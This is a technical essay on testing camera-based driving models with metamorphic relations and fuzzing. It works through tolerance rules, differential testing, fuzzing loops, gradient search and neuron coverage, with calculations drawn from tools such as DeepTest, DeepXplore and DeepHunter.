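With λ = 1 the rule would be too strict, because some unaltered images have errors above the average for their set. If the errors followed a normal distribution around zero, about a third of the unaltered images would break the rule at λ = 1, and about one in forty at λ = 5. A tester can find these images by applying the rule to the unaltered images first.

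Tian and colleagues highlight their results for λ = 5. For Chauffeur, whose printed error is 0.06, this gives

$$(\hat{\theta}_i-\theta_{ti})^2\le 5\times 0.06=0.30,\qquad |\hat{\theta}_i-\theta_{ti}|\le\sqrt{0.30}\approx 0.55,$$

and 0.55 on the scaled range is about 13.7 degrees.

That is a very loose limit. If the human steered at zero on a straight road and the model steers 13 degrees to the left in fog, the image still passes. Tian and colleagues define the angle at the front wheels, so a car with 2.8 metres between its axles that held 13 degrees would turn in a circle of about 12 metres' radius. Starting from the middle of an ordinary lane, it would begin to leave the lane within five metres. The model may correct itself in the next frame, but a test of single images cannot show whether it does.

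The rule can also miss a large change between the two outputs. If the human went straight and the model steers 12.5 degrees left on the original image and 12.5 degrees right on the foggy one, both squared errors are 0.25. Both are within the limit, so there is no violation even though the fog changed the steering by 25 degrees. The bound of 10 or 20 degrees in *DeepRoad* would have caught this.

The tolerance is also looser for less accurate models. The same λ gives a tolerance of 12.5 degrees for Rambo and 17.7 degrees for Epoch, which had the largest error of the three. Failure counts for the three models are therefore not directly comparable, and a developer could lower a model's count by making the model less accurate on ordinary images.

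All these limits assume that the printed errors are mean squared errors. If they are root mean squared errors, as the contest's scoring suggests, Chauffeur's mean squared error is 0.0036 and the limit at λ = 5 falls to about 3.4 degrees, which is far more sensible. It is unclear from the paper which limit the tool applied. Anyone reusing the rule should calculate the limit in degrees and consider whether a car could safely be that far off.

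### Dropping transformations that change the answer

A looser tolerance does not help when the transformation changes the correct answer, as a 30-degree rotation can. To filter out such settings, Tian and colleagues computed the model's mean squared error over all the images altered at each setting, and kept the setting only if

$$|\text{MSE}_{(trans,param)}-\text{MSE}_{orig}|\le\varepsilon.$$

The average error can jump because the transformation has made the old labels wrong, or because the labels are still right and the model handles the transformation badly. The filter relies on the first explanation being more likely, but it cannot distinguish the two cases.

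The filter removes a transformation setting if it raises the model's average squared error by more than ε, so a count of zero failures can mean that the model coped well or that it did so badly that the filter removed the setting. For example, suppose 1,000 images are blurred at one setting, ε is 0.03 and, for simplicity, the squared error on every original is 0.06. If the blur makes the model miss by 25 degrees on 20 images, the average rises by about 0.019, the setting stays and the tool counts 20 failures. If the model misses by that much on 50 images, the average rises by 0.047, the filter removes the setting and the tool counts none. Tian and colleagues found 23 failures under shear for Rambo and none for the other two models, and took this as a sign that models differ in their weaknesses. The difference could equally have arisen because the filter removed different settings for each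 model.

They did not filter fog or rain images, reasoning that fog and rain should not change the steering. They also did not filter the images from their guided search, each of which combines several transformations. Epoch's reported error rose from 0.10 on original images to 0.18 in fog. That increase exceeds 0.05, the largest ε they tried, so the filter would have removed all of Epoch's fog images.

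### What the rule counted

The following counts cover all three models. "Simple" means the seven transformations with numerical settings, filtered at ε = 0.03.

| | Simple | Fog | Rain | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations at λ = 1 | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 |
| Violations at λ = 3 | 2,414 | 5,452 | 1,483 | 930 |
| Violations at λ = 5 | 330 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 |
| Violations at λ = 10 | 3 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 |
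| False alarms found by hand at λ = 5 | 27 | 34 | 23 | 46 |

The paper's running text swaps the fog and rain figures and gives 821 for the guided search, but its tables agree with each other and with the stated total of 6,339. The results were published in 2018 and cover contest models that developers have long superseded, but they still show how the rule behaves.

For simple transformations, the result depends largely on the tester's choice of λ, since the count falls from over 23,000 to three as λ goes from 1 to 10. It also depends on ε. At λ = 5, the count rises from 95 with ε = 0.01 to 641 with ε = 0.05. The fog count changes much less with λ and is still 2,801 at λ = 10, so many of the outputs in fog must have been far from the human's angle. Changing λ cannot show whether a human could have steered through that fog.

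Tian and colleagues then checked the 6,339 violations by hand and judged 130 of them, about 2%, to be false alarms because the model's output was safe. The share was 8% for simple transformations and under 1% for fog. They call the check subjective and approximate, and the reviewers had built the tool themselves. The low rate is also expected with so loose a limit, since an output more than 12 degrees away from the human's will usually look wrong. They did not count unsafe outputs among the images that passed, which a loose limit makes more common.

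### Letting models judge each other

A tester can compare models instead of using labels or metamorphic relations. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, trained three variants of NVIDIA's DAVE-2 network on the Udacity recordings. One followed the original design, another removed a normalisation layer and set the starting weights differently, and the third had fewer layers. Their tool alters an image until one network disagrees with the others, while also trying to activate neurons not yet activated. In one example, the car correctly turns left in the original image but turns right into a guardrail in a slightly darker version.

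The test compares different networks' outputs on the same altered image, so it does not depend on the original answer for the seed image. If a rotation changes the correct steering, the change applies to every network, and a disagreement still suggests that at least one is wrong. The strict relation and the rule in *DeepTest* both lack this advantage.

Pei and colleagues changed only the brightness of 2,000 seed images and found between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements for each network. It is hard to say how many were dangerous. Their published algorithm compares class labels, such as "car" and "face", but a steering network outputs a number, and two networks almost never output exactly the same one. Comparing only the direction of the turn, as in their examples, works poorly because it would count half a degree left and half a degree right as a disagreement, but not 2 degrees left and 20 degrees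 left. A proper comparison requires a tolerance in degrees, which brings back the problem of choosing one.

Like any differential test, the method misses mistakes that all the models share. Pei and colleagues consider such mistakes unlikely in practice because developers mostly build and train their networks independently, but their three driving networks are variants of one design trained on the same images. Models can also be too similar for the method to work. When Pei and colleagues trained two digit-recognising networks on sets that differed by one image out of 60,000, the tool found no disagreement within 1,000 steps.

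A disagreement between models does not show which one is wrong. Pei and colleagues suggest labelling generated images by majority vote, but with three networks, the correct one is outvoted whenever the other two make the same error.

### When the right answer moves with the image

Models that detect objects or label pixels need rules of a different shape, because their output includes positions. *TigAug*, the tool for testing traffic-light detectors, uses two relations. For rain, blur and other changes that leave the lights alone, a model $m$ should give the same output for the altered image $\tau(i)$ as for the original $i$. When the tool moves or recolours the lights themselves, the expected output has to change in the same way:

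$$m(\tau(i))\approx m(i)\qquad\text{or}\qquad m(\tau(i))\approx\tau(m(i))$$

Using the wrong relation causes false alarms. For example, if the tool moves a light completely outside its old bounding box and the tester forgets to move the label, a perfect detection scores zero.

The tolerance here is a minimum overlap between the detected box and the labelled one, measured by intersection over union. Lu's team averages the results over ten thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95. If a light is 20 pixels wide and the detected box sits 4 pixels too far right, the overlap is 16/24, or 0.67, which passes four of the ten thresholds. For a distant light 10 pixels wide, the same error gives 6/14, or 0.43, and fails all of them. The rule is much stricter for small lights, although a 4-pixel error hardly matters if the car only has to detect whether the light is red. A stricter check on colour and a looser one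 on position would match the driving requirement better.

Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan (2022), in *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems*, also use an expected answer that changes with the scene. They compare the interpretation specified for each generated image with the perception system's, at far lower cost than having people annotate real images. This works only if the edit makes only the change the tester intended. *How Multi-Modal LLMs Reshape Visual Deep Learning Testing* (2024) points out that an edit that also alters things meant to stay the same can invalidate the expected answer and produce false alarms.

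### Driving properties and where they stop holding

Every property has conditions under which it fails, and a tester who leaves them out will record correct behaviour as errors.

| Change to the image or scene | Expected response | When the property fails |
|---|---|---|
| Thin fog or light rain | Steering stays about the same | The fog hides the lane |
| Brighter or darker image | Steering stays about the same | The markings vanish into white or black |
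| Small rotation or shift | Steering stays about the same | The change is large, or the model should correct for it |
| Mirror image | Steering reverses | Traffic rules or signs matter |
| Day becomes night | The car slows down | The car is already stationary |
| Another road user appears | Steering around an obstacle stays the same | The newcomer blocks the way around |
| Something covers part of an object | The model still detects the object | Too little of it remains visible |

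Some published properties omit such limits. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) lists a relation under which neither the density nor the direction of fog should affect the steering. Taken literally, this requires a model to steer correctly through fog that hides the whole road. Researchers now also use language models to propose relations, and these can lack limits too. One relation from ChatGPT in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise* (2025) requires that partially covered objects still be detected, without specifying how much may be covered.

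Rotation is harder because the correct steering angle can depend on why the image is tilted. If a loose bracket has tilted the camera by 30 degrees, the driver's original angle is still correct because the road has not moved. If the camera is level and the scene really slopes, a different angle may be correct. The property therefore has to specify which situation the rotation represents. Sideways shifts have the same problem because they can represent either a displaced camera or a displaced car.

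Mirroring looks like the simplest driving property to check, since a left bend becomes a right bend and the steering should only change sign. *MarMot* (2023), a monitor that checks metamorphic relations while the car drives, measures the violation as $|s+s_f|$, where $s$ is the steering for the camera image and $s_f$ is that for its mirror image. If the model gives +6 degrees for one and −4 for the other, the violation is 2 degrees. The relation assumes a forward-facing camera in the middle of the car. *Robust Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Vehicles using End-to-End Imitation Learning*, which uses mirrored images for training, leaves out the side cameras because mirroring swaps the left and right viewpoints.

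*Robust Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Vehicles using End-to-End Imitation Learning* (2020) excludes side-camera images, which matters for testing too, because such an image would violate the relation even if the model steered perfectly.

Traffic rules complicate mirroring more than geometry does. In a country that drives on the right, mirroring a two-way road puts the car in the left-hand lane, and a model that correctly tries to move back to the right violates the relation. *MarMot* restricts the relation to lane-keeping, since drivers can usually overtake on only one side. *Evaluating Human Trajectory Prediction with Metamorphic Testing* (2024) notes that the word "Slow" painted on a street becomes unreadable when mirrored, but that a map of labelled regions remains valid because it contains no text.

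*Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025) suggests that these differences affect real networks. On left-hand roads, a model trained only on mirrored American images did worse than one trained on the originals, and its predictions swung between −60 and +80 degrees. The paper attributes this to mirrored signs and reversed lanes. But after further training on real left-hand driving, the model first trained on mirrored images did best.

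Testers also have to decide how long a violation must last before it counts as an error. *MarMot* combines the scores of several recent frames so that a single odd frame does not raise an alarm, and sets the alarm threshold in proportion to the highest score seen in the training data. *AutoMT* (2025), which draws its relations from traffic rules, takes the median of the predicted speed and steering over the frames of each test. A median suppresses brief glitches, but it can hide a serious error that lasts nearly half the clip.

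For models with memory, such as Chauffeur, the tester must also restore the model's internal state before running the altered image. Otherwise the two outputs may differ because of images the model processed in between.

Properties written for steering need to be changed for models that also control speed. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) includes the rule that a car should slow down when day turns to night, so a model that kept its output the same would fail. In newer models that predict a path for the next five seconds, steering and speed requirements apply to the same output. At 15 metres per second, the path ends 75 metres ahead. If the model sensibly slows to 12 metres per second in fog, it ends at 60 metres. A point-by-point comparison would report an error of 15 metres even though both paths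 follow the middle of the lane. The tester can avoid this false alarm by measuring the sideways distance between the two paths and checking the speed with a separate property.

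## Running the fuzzing loop

Once testers have chosen their transformations and a property, they can try every setting of each single transformation on every seed image. Tian and colleagues did this with seven operations at ten settings each, which gives 70 altered copies per seed. Combining two different operations gives 2,100 copies per seed, and combining three gives 35,000. If each of the seven operations can be absent or present at any of its ten settings, there are about 19 million combinations. A fuzzer tries only a small part of these and uses the results so far to choose what to try next.

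### The steps of the loop

Fuzzers for neural networks mostly follow a loop that programmers had already developed for ordinary software. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *DeepHunter*, adapted it roughly as follows:

1. The tester fills a pool with seed images, usually ones for which the model's output is acceptable.
2. The fuzzer picks an image from the pool.
3. It alters ("mutates") the image, for example by choosing a transformation and a setting at random.
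4. It runs the model on the new image and records the output, often together with the activity of the neurons inside the network.
5. It checks the property and saves the image as a failure if the output violates it.
6. It computes a feedback signal, which measures whether the image made the network do something new.
7. If the signal is favourable, the image joins the pool. Otherwise the fuzzer discards it and returns to step 2, until the budget runs out.

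An altered image that passes the property check can still join the pool if it activates new neurons. Later rounds can then alter it again, so the fuzzer reaches combinations of changes that nobody listed in advance.

Tools differ in what they do with failures. Xie and colleagues' fuzzer puts a failing image on the list of failures and never alters it again. Zhang and Sui (2026), in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks*, return failures to the pool and favour them. Each image there has a weight, called its energy, with 10 points for activating a new neuron and 100 for violating the property, and the chance of picking image $b$ is

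$$P(b)=\frac{e_b}{\sum_j e_j}.$$

If the pool holds nine images with energy 10 and one failing image with energy 100, the fuzzer picks the failing image 53% of the time. Failures accumulate quickly this way, but many will be slight variations on one another.

### Three rounds of the greedy search in *DeepTest*

The search in *DeepTest* always applies two transformations at once and remembers which ones were useful. Its feedback signal is neuron coverage, the share of neurons that the images so far have activated. Suppose the tool takes up an image of a straight road. It starts with an empty queue of useful transformations, and the first three rounds might go like this (the numbers are invented):

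| Round | First transformation | Second transformation | Newly activated neurons | Decision | Queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rotation by 6 degrees, picked at random | Brightness, β = 50 | 12 | Keep as image A | Rotation, brightness |
| 2 | Rotation by 3 degrees, from the queue | Averaging blur, 3×3 | 5 | Keep as image B | Brightness, rotation, blur |
| 3 | Brightness, β = 20, from the queue | Translation by 10 pixels | 0 | Discard | Rotation, blur |

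All three rounds start from the original road image. The tool reuses only the kind of transformation and draws a new setting each time, so the rotation angle in round 2 differs from the one in round 1. It always picks the second transformation at random. The tool removes brightness from the queue in round 3 because it brought nothing new, but may still pick it at random later.

The tool counts its failed attempts, and when there are too many it switches from the original to the newest image on its stack, here image B, which it removes from the stack. It empties the queue and starts applying pairs of transformations to B. Any image it keeps from B has four transformations, and images made from those have six. The algorithm can rotate an image by 30 degrees and then by another 30.

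This search does not use the model's steering error. Tian and colleagues ran it on 100 seeds and checked the resulting images against their tolerance rule. The search kept 254 images for Chauffeur's convolutional network, and 89 of them (35%) were failures at λ = 5. For Epoch, 65 of 221 images were failures (29%), and for Rambo, 666 of 864 (77%). The stacking may be responsible for these very high rates. The published experiments do not compare failures with those from pairs stacked at random, without the coverage signal, so they do not show how much the guidance contributed.

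### Searching with gradients

A random search tries changes without predicting which will disturb the model, but a program that has the network's weights can calculate this. For each pixel, it computes how much the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The list of these numbers is called the gradient. The program then moves every pixel a little in the direction that disturbs the output more, and repeats.

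Pei and colleagues used this method, gradient ascent, to make similar networks disagree. Their search starts from an image that all the networks put in the same class $c$. It picks one network $j$ to push away from the others and one neuron $n$ that no image has yet activated, and it increases

$$\text{obj}(x)=\sum_{k\neq j}F_k(x)[c]-\lambda_1F_j(x)[c]+\lambda_2f_n(x),$$

where $F_k(x)[c]$ is network $k$'s score for class $c$ and $f_n(x)$ is the neuron's output. Leave the neuron aside, set $\lambda_1$ to 1 and suppose three networks score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. The objective is 0.8. If a change to the image brings the scores to 0.85, 0.8 and 0.3, it rises to 1.35, because the third network has dropped out of the agreement.

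Left unrestricted, this produces changes that look nothing like weather. Fog pulls all the pixels in a region towards the same grey. A gradient step can brighten one pixel and darken its neighbour, in a speckled pattern too faint for a person to notice. Such patterns matter if someone might tamper with the camera signal, but a camera is very unlikely to record one by chance. Pei and colleagues therefore let users add constraints. Their lighting constraint makes every pixel change by the same amount β, so the only thing left to decide is whether to brighten or darken. The chain rule gives the answer as the sign of

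$$\frac{d\,\text{obj}}{d\beta}=\sum_i\frac{\partial\,\text{obj}}{\partial x_i}.$$

This keeps the images plausible but loses most of the gradient's advantage. For the disagreement part of the objective, a tester could get the same answer by running the networks on a slightly brighter and a slightly darker copy of each image, without access to the weights.

With the lighting constraint, Pei and colleagues' tool, DeepXplore, produced disagreements on most of its 2,000 driving seeds. It did much worse in *XMutant* (Chen, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025), producing only 44 misclassified digits from 2,000 seeds. In that setup, it could add noise only in a small window in the upper left corner, where a handwritten digit usually has no ink. The difference in constraints explains a large part of the gap, so a low score for DeepXplore in another paper's comparison is weak evidence about how it would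 do on road images.

*DLFuzz* (2018) presents a version that needs only one network, so testers don't have to find or train several comparable models. It follows the gradient to change the prediction and raise neuron coverage at the same time, keeps the changes to the image very small, and counts an error when the predictions for the original and altered images differ. For steering angles, this error rule would need a tolerance in degrees. The experiments covered six networks for handwritten digits and for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, but included no driving images. When Chen and colleagues ran the tool on their digits, it turned 60% of the seeds into misclassified images.

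Gradient search also requires the model's weights, which a carmaker may not have if it bought the finished model from a supplier. It works only through operations that the program can differentiate, so it cannot adjust a rain effect made in Photoshop.

### Many images at once

Graphics processors can run a network on a hundred images in little more time than on one, yet many fuzzers alter and check a single image per round. Zhang and Sui rebuilt the loop so that selection, mutation, the property check and the feedback work on a batch. Each item in the batch is a specification consisting of an image, a permitted range for every pixel, and the requirement that the predicted class stay the same. On average, half of the mutations follow the gradient, and the rest are random noise or jumps towards the edge of the permitted range. If a mutation pushes a pixel outside its range, the fuzzer moves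 the pixel back to the nearest permitted value.

Each pixel's step size is its allowed range multiplied by a scale factor. With a factor of 0.1, a pixel that may vary between 100 and 120 moves by 2 per step, and one with a range of 100 to 200 moves by 10. Zhang and Sui also tried one average step for all pixels, which worked almost as well.

The tests covered six networks and more than 400 specifications. Throughput rose by a factor of 34 to 40 on two sets of general photographs. On traffic signs, the only images related to driving, it rose about fivefold, from 80 to 418 images per second. The traffic-sign networks are small and fast even when they process one image at a time, and their batches held only 14 or 15 specifications.

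The batch version found 75,208 violations on traffic signs, compared with 19,229 for the sequential version. The batch version ran for 60 seconds on each of three networks at 418 images per second, so it generated about 75,200 images, and nearly all of them were violations. There were at most 45 traffic-sign specifications, so each was violated more than 1,600 times on average. The number of specifications violated at least once would be a far more useful result.

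Zhang and Sui attribute the gain mainly to speed. But the sequential version had 60 seconds for each specification, enough to test over 200,000 images at its slower rate, and fewer than one in ten of those failed. Its fixed step size may also account for some of the difference. The batch version's reported time to the first violation ranged from 0.06 seconds on traffic signs to about 1.2 seconds on one of the sets of photographs, but the sequential version's was just over 60 seconds on all three sets of images. That is so close to the time limit that it probably reflects when the program saved its results.

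### Searching without gradients

The fuzzer in *TensorFuzz* (2018) lets the tester define the property to check by writing a small function that recognises a fault. Its test for novelty is also more flexible than counting active neurons. It records some of the network's activations as a list of numbers, finds the most similar list it has stored, and adds the input to its pool if the distance between the two exceeds a limit. If the stored list is (0.2, 0.9) and the limit is 0.5, the fuzzer discards an image that gives (0.3, 0.9), which is only 0.1 away, and keeps one that gives (0.9, 0.1), which is about 1.06 away. When the limit is too low, the fuzzer keeps nearly every image and the pool fills with near-copies, but when it is too high, the pool stops growing.

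The survey *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) reports that this fuzzer beat random search at three tasks: finding inputs that make a badly built network return an invalid number, finding inputs on which a network and its compressed version disagree, and finding undesirable behaviour in a language model that works letter by letter. None of these tasks involved driving images, but the second applies well to driving models because developers often compress a model to fit the computer in a car. A tester could require the full and compressed versions to steer within half a degree of each other. This check needs no label, and it still makes sense on a badly distorted image because both versions receive the same image.

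Xie and colleagues had the problem that *DeepTest* leaves open, namely how to stack transformations without ruining the image. Their fuzzer uses four operations that change pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur and noise) and four that move pixels (translation, scaling, shearing and rotation). An image may undergo only one operation of the second kind in its whole history. It may undergo any number of the first kind, provided the total change stays within bounds. If $L_0$ is the number of pixels that have changed and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any of them, the image must satisfy

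$$L_0<\alpha\cdot\text{size}\qquad\text{or}\qquad L_\infty<\beta\cdot255,$$

with α and β between 0 and 1. Take a grey image of 10,000 pixels, α = 0.02 and β = 0.2. Either fewer than 200 pixels change, by any amount, or no pixel changes by 51 or more. Brightening the image by 20 twice is allowed, but a third time would bring the change to 60, and the fuzzer rejects the result.

After a rotation, almost every pixel differs from the one previously in its place, even though the scene looks the same. The fuzzer therefore applies the same rotation to the unmodified seed and measures later changes against the rotated seed.

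The pixel limit suits road images poorly, because even moderate fog can raise the pixel values of dark asphalt by more than 51. In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) kept most of Xie and colleagues' loop but dropped such limits, reasoning that they suit tests against deliberate attacks and exclude changes in weather and lighting. Their mutator applies fog, rain, motion blur and similar effects. Without the limits, the tests again depend on choosing a sensible strength for each effect.

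Xie and colleagues tried their fuzzer on seven networks for handwritten digits, small photographs and ImageNet pictures, again without driving images. The fuzzer found misclassified images and cases where a compressed network made errors.

*CAGFuzz* (Zhang, Dai and Pelliccione, 2019) replaced the hand-written operations with a learned generator. The tool splits a dataset in half and trains a CycleGAN, a pair of generators that translate images from each half into the style of the other. It mutates an image by translating it and then translating it back, which leaves small differences from the original. A separate network, VGG-19, then reduces the original and the new image to vectors of 4,096 numbers each, and the tool measures their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. It keeps the five candidates most similar to the original and adds those that increase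 neuron coverage to the pool.

Zhang and colleagues took 2,000 correctly classified images from each of three datasets, altered each image once with each of four methods, and counted the errors. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel one small step along the gradient.

| Images | FGSM | DeepXplore | *DeepHunter*'s eight transformations | *CAGFuzz* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 162 | 34 | 670 | 894 |
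| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 69 | 20 | 193 | 284 |
| ImageNet | 278 | 18 | 456 | 720 |

They had no public code for *DeepHunter*, so they programmed its eight transformations themselves. The table therefore compares the learned generator with those transformations, not really with Xie and colleagues' search. None of the images shows a road from a driver's seat, and the method seems a poor fit for driving models anyway, because an engineer who learns that a model fails on an image after a round trip through a generator cannot connect the failure to fog, glare or any other operating condition.

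### Using explanations to direct the changes

Chen and colleagues used information from inside the network, in the form of a saliency map (or heatmap), to choose where to make an ordinary change. They tested this on a DAVE-2 model driving in Udacity's simulator, where they changed the shape of the road. This method adds no speckled noise or other artificial effects to the camera images.

A row of 12 control points defines the centre line of each road. The car drives the road once, and the tool computes a heatmap $H_t$ for every camera frame. It then measures how much consecutive heatmaps of $w\times h$ pixels differ:

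$$\nabla H_t=\frac{1}{wh}\sum_{i,j}\left|H_{t-1}[i,j]-H_t[i,j]\right|$$

Earlier work had linked abrupt changes in the heatmap to poor driving. The tool averages these changes over the stretch of road after each control point and is more likely to move points with high averages. It shifts the chosen point sideways by half the width of the road, which sharpens or adds a bend, and the car drives again. A run counts as a failure if the car leaves the road.

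Chen and colleagues compared the method with DeepJanus, an older generator that chooses both the point and the side at random. They started from 60 random roads and dropped five on which the car failed before any change. The table gives the percentage of the remaining 55 roads that had led to a failure after a given number of changes, with Grad-CAM++ as the heatmap method.

| Changes | DeepJanus | Heatmap picks the point, random side | Towards the side with more attention | Towards the side with less attention |
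|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 | 49 | 36 | 42 |
| 10 | 51 | 75 | 75 | 87 |
| 15 | 65 | 85 | 95 | 93 |
| 20 | 75 | 95 | 95 | 93 |
| 30 | 84 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

The heatmap clearly helps in choosing the point, at least early on. By the end the gap is 52 roads against 46. It does not seem to help in choosing the side, since moving towards the less important side worked as well as moving towards the more important one. Direction mattered a lot on handwritten digits. With one heatmap method, moving a point of the digit's outline towards the centre of attention made 77% of the seeds fail within 200 changes, against 24% for a random direction and 15% for DeepJanus.

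Cutting a few rounds saves more time in a simulator than on stored images, because each simulator round means driving the whole road again. Computing the heatmaps adds comparatively little time to each round.

### Seeds, budget and duplicates

The tester first chooses the seed images, and the usual advice is to leave out those the model already gets wrong. If the model steers ten degrees off on an untouched image, it will probably be about as wrong on every lightly altered copy, and the fuzzer will report many failures that the alterations didn't cause. Failures at even the weakest settings are a sign of this problem. Tian and colleagues measured an average squared error of 0.41 on their failing images and 0.035 on the corresponding originals, so most of their failures seem to come from the transformations.

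A large collection of seeds does not help if the fuzzer keeps returning to the same few. Vekariya and colleagues started from every correctly classified test image in four datasets, one of them German traffic signs, and counted how many seeds led to at least one misclassified image within 15,000 rounds. They compared three ways of picking the next image:

- The rule from *TensorFuzz* chooses among six candidates, the five newest images in the pool and one drawn from the whole pool. Only 7% of the seeds led to a failure.
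- Xie and colleagues' rule lowers an image's chance of selection each time the fuzzer uses it, down to a fixed minimum. The share was 65%.
- Vekariya and colleagues' own rule skips any seed that has already had about 100 turns, counting those of its altered descendants. The share was 78%.

The first result follows almost directly from the rule. One selection in six comes from the whole pool, or about 2,500 in 15,000 rounds, so most of the 12,593 traffic-sign seeds are never selected. CAGFuzz probably has the same problem, because it favors new images even more strongly: an image's weight shrinks exponentially with its age.

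On photographs of house numbers, the two better rules each reached only about 48% of the seeds. Vekariya and colleagues suggest that many of those seeds produced no new coverage, but a simpler explanation is that there were too few rounds. The dataset supplied 24,166 seeds, so if each round starts from one seed, 15,000 rounds could reach at most 62% of them. On the dataset with the fewest seeds, 7,400, the team's own rule reached 99%. A tester who sees a low percentage should compare the number of rounds with the number of seeds before blaming the selection rule.

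Computing the feedback signal also takes time. With a signal that measures only how far an image lies from the centre of its class in the network's internal representation, 15,000 rounds took about two hours on average. The same number of rounds took more than 18 hours with neuron coverage and more than 52 with a finer-grained version of it. Final coverage was broadly similar in all three cases. Comparing tools by number of rounds hides these differences in running time, so tools should also be compared at equal running time.

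Most experiments stop after a fixed time or number of rounds. Vekariya and colleagues chose 15,000 rounds because their coverage measures had levelled off by then. A curve of failures over time is a better guide. If it is still climbing at the end, the budget was too small. The stopping point can also affect comparisons between tools. For example, Chen and colleagues' method looks more than twice as good as DeepJanus after five changes but only slightly better after thirty.

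Because fuzzing searches for failures, the ones it finds give a distorted estimate of how often a model fails under a combination such as moderate fog, some blur and low light. *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) estimates such rates by running all tests with at most two transformations and predicting the rest. With three transformations at six levels each, counting "none" as a level, that means running 91 of the 216 combinations. If the transformations act independently, the method multiplies the model's accuracies under each one, so a model that is right on 90%, 80% and 70% of images under three separate changes should be right on 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, under all three. If they interact, it uses a learned predictor instead. On five image and language tasks, the estimates of average robustness were within 7% and required 60 to 80% fewer runs of the model. The method predicts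 only how often the model will fail, so an engineer who wants to see a failure under three changes still has to generate the image.

Finally, the tester has to deal with near-duplicate failures. Zhang and Sui compute a hash, a short code derived from an image's exact bytes, and reject images whose hash is already in the pool. This catches only exact copies, since an image that differs by a single step in one pixel gets a different hash and counts as new. On traffic signs, Vekariya and colleagues' runs produced 190,984 misclassified images from 12,593 seeds, at least 15 per seed on average, and many of these presumably show the same weakness at slightly different strengths. A failure count that keeps rising while the number of seeds with a failure stays flat suggests this kind of repetition. Grouping the failures by seed and combination of transformations, then keeping the mildest in each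 group, leaves a much shorter list, made up of the images in which a person can most easily see what the model should have done.

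## Guiding the search by neuron coverage, and whether it helps

Most of the fuzzers described so far keep an altered image if it raises neuron coverage. Coverage can be measured without labels or a definition of what counts as an error. It helps the search only if images that activate new neurons are more likely to expose bad steering, which researchers have disputed since at least 2019.

### Counting active neurons

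Pei and colleagues introduced the measure in 2017. For a network with neurons $N$, a set of test images $T$ and a threshold $t$,

$$\text{NC}(T,t)=\frac{|\{n\in N:\ \text{out}(n,x)>t\ \text{for some}\ x\in T\}|}{|N|},$$

where $\text{out}(n,x)$ is the neuron's output for image $x$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 within its layer. One image above the threshold is enough to cover a neuron for good, so adding images never lowers the coverage.

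The rescaling can make a neuron count as active even though its own output has not changed. Suppose a layer's outputs run from 0 to 10 and one neuron outputs 1, which becomes 0.1. If a darker image cuts the layer's highest output to 4 and that neuron still outputs 1, its rescaled value is 0.25, which is above an activation threshold of 0.2.

Measured neuron coverage depends heavily on the choice of threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports that unaltered road images covered 78% of the neurons in a DAVE-2 steering network at a threshold of 0, 13% at 0.2, 2.5% at 0.5 and 0.7% at 0.75.

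Neuron coverage also depends on how neurons are counted. A neuron in a fully connected layer outputs one number, but a convolutional filter outputs a grid of numbers, one for each position in the image. Tian and colleagues treat each filter as one neuron, average its grid and compare the average with a threshold of 0.2. A filter that responds strongly to a lane marking in one place can therefore count as inactive. For example, a 3×3 grid with one value of 0.9 and eight zeros averages 0.1. For recurrent layers such as Chauffeur's LSTM, they unroll the loop into one copy of the layer per time step and count the neurons in each copy separately.

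Harel-Canada and colleagues list 82,669 neurons for DAVE-2, which is the total if every grid position counts as a neuron. Counting one neuron per filter gives about 1,560 for the same network. A coverage percentage therefore means little without the threshold and the counting rule.

### What the search in *DeepTest* gained

Tian and colleagues counted 1,427 neurons in Chauffeur's convolutional part. Their 100 seed images activated 658 of them (46%). Applying seven transformations at ten settings each gave 7,000 images, which together activated 1,065 neurons (75%). The guided search reached 1,250 (88%) with 254 images.

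| Network | 100 seeds | 7,000 images with one transformation each | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur, convolutional part | 46% | 75% | 88% |
| Epoch | 25% | 41% | 51% |
| Rambo, first component | 44% | 57% | 64% |
| Rambo, second component | 30% | 58% | 70% |
| Rambo, third component | 97% | 97% | 98% |

The comparison somewhat favors the search. The 254 images exclude those the search tried and discarded, and random pairs of transformations would have been a fairer baseline than single ones.

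Rambo's third component holds 13,473 of the model's 18,899 neurons, and ordinary photographs had already activated 97% of them. The search could add very little coverage there, yet Rambo accounted for 666 of the 820 failures among the guided images. High coverage on the seeds therefore did not indicate that the model was safe. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) notes more generally that testers can still find faulty behaviour after every neuron has been active at least once.

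Guiding the search by coverage also favours particular transformations. In Chauffeur's convolutional part, rotating an image typically raised the number of active neurons by 134% over the seed, shearing by 113%, translation by 99%, blur by 28% and scaling by less than 1%. The three transformations with the largest increases all move the road in the image, so they are also among those most likely to change the correct steering angle.

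Neuron coverage is almost useless for guiding a fuzzer in the LSTM part, because practically the same neurons would activate however the fuzzer changed the image. Tian and colleagues compared the sets of neurons activated by two different transformations of the same image, using the Jaccard distance, which is the share of the combined set that belongs to only one of the two. The median distance was 0.53 for the convolutional part and 0.002 for the LSTM.

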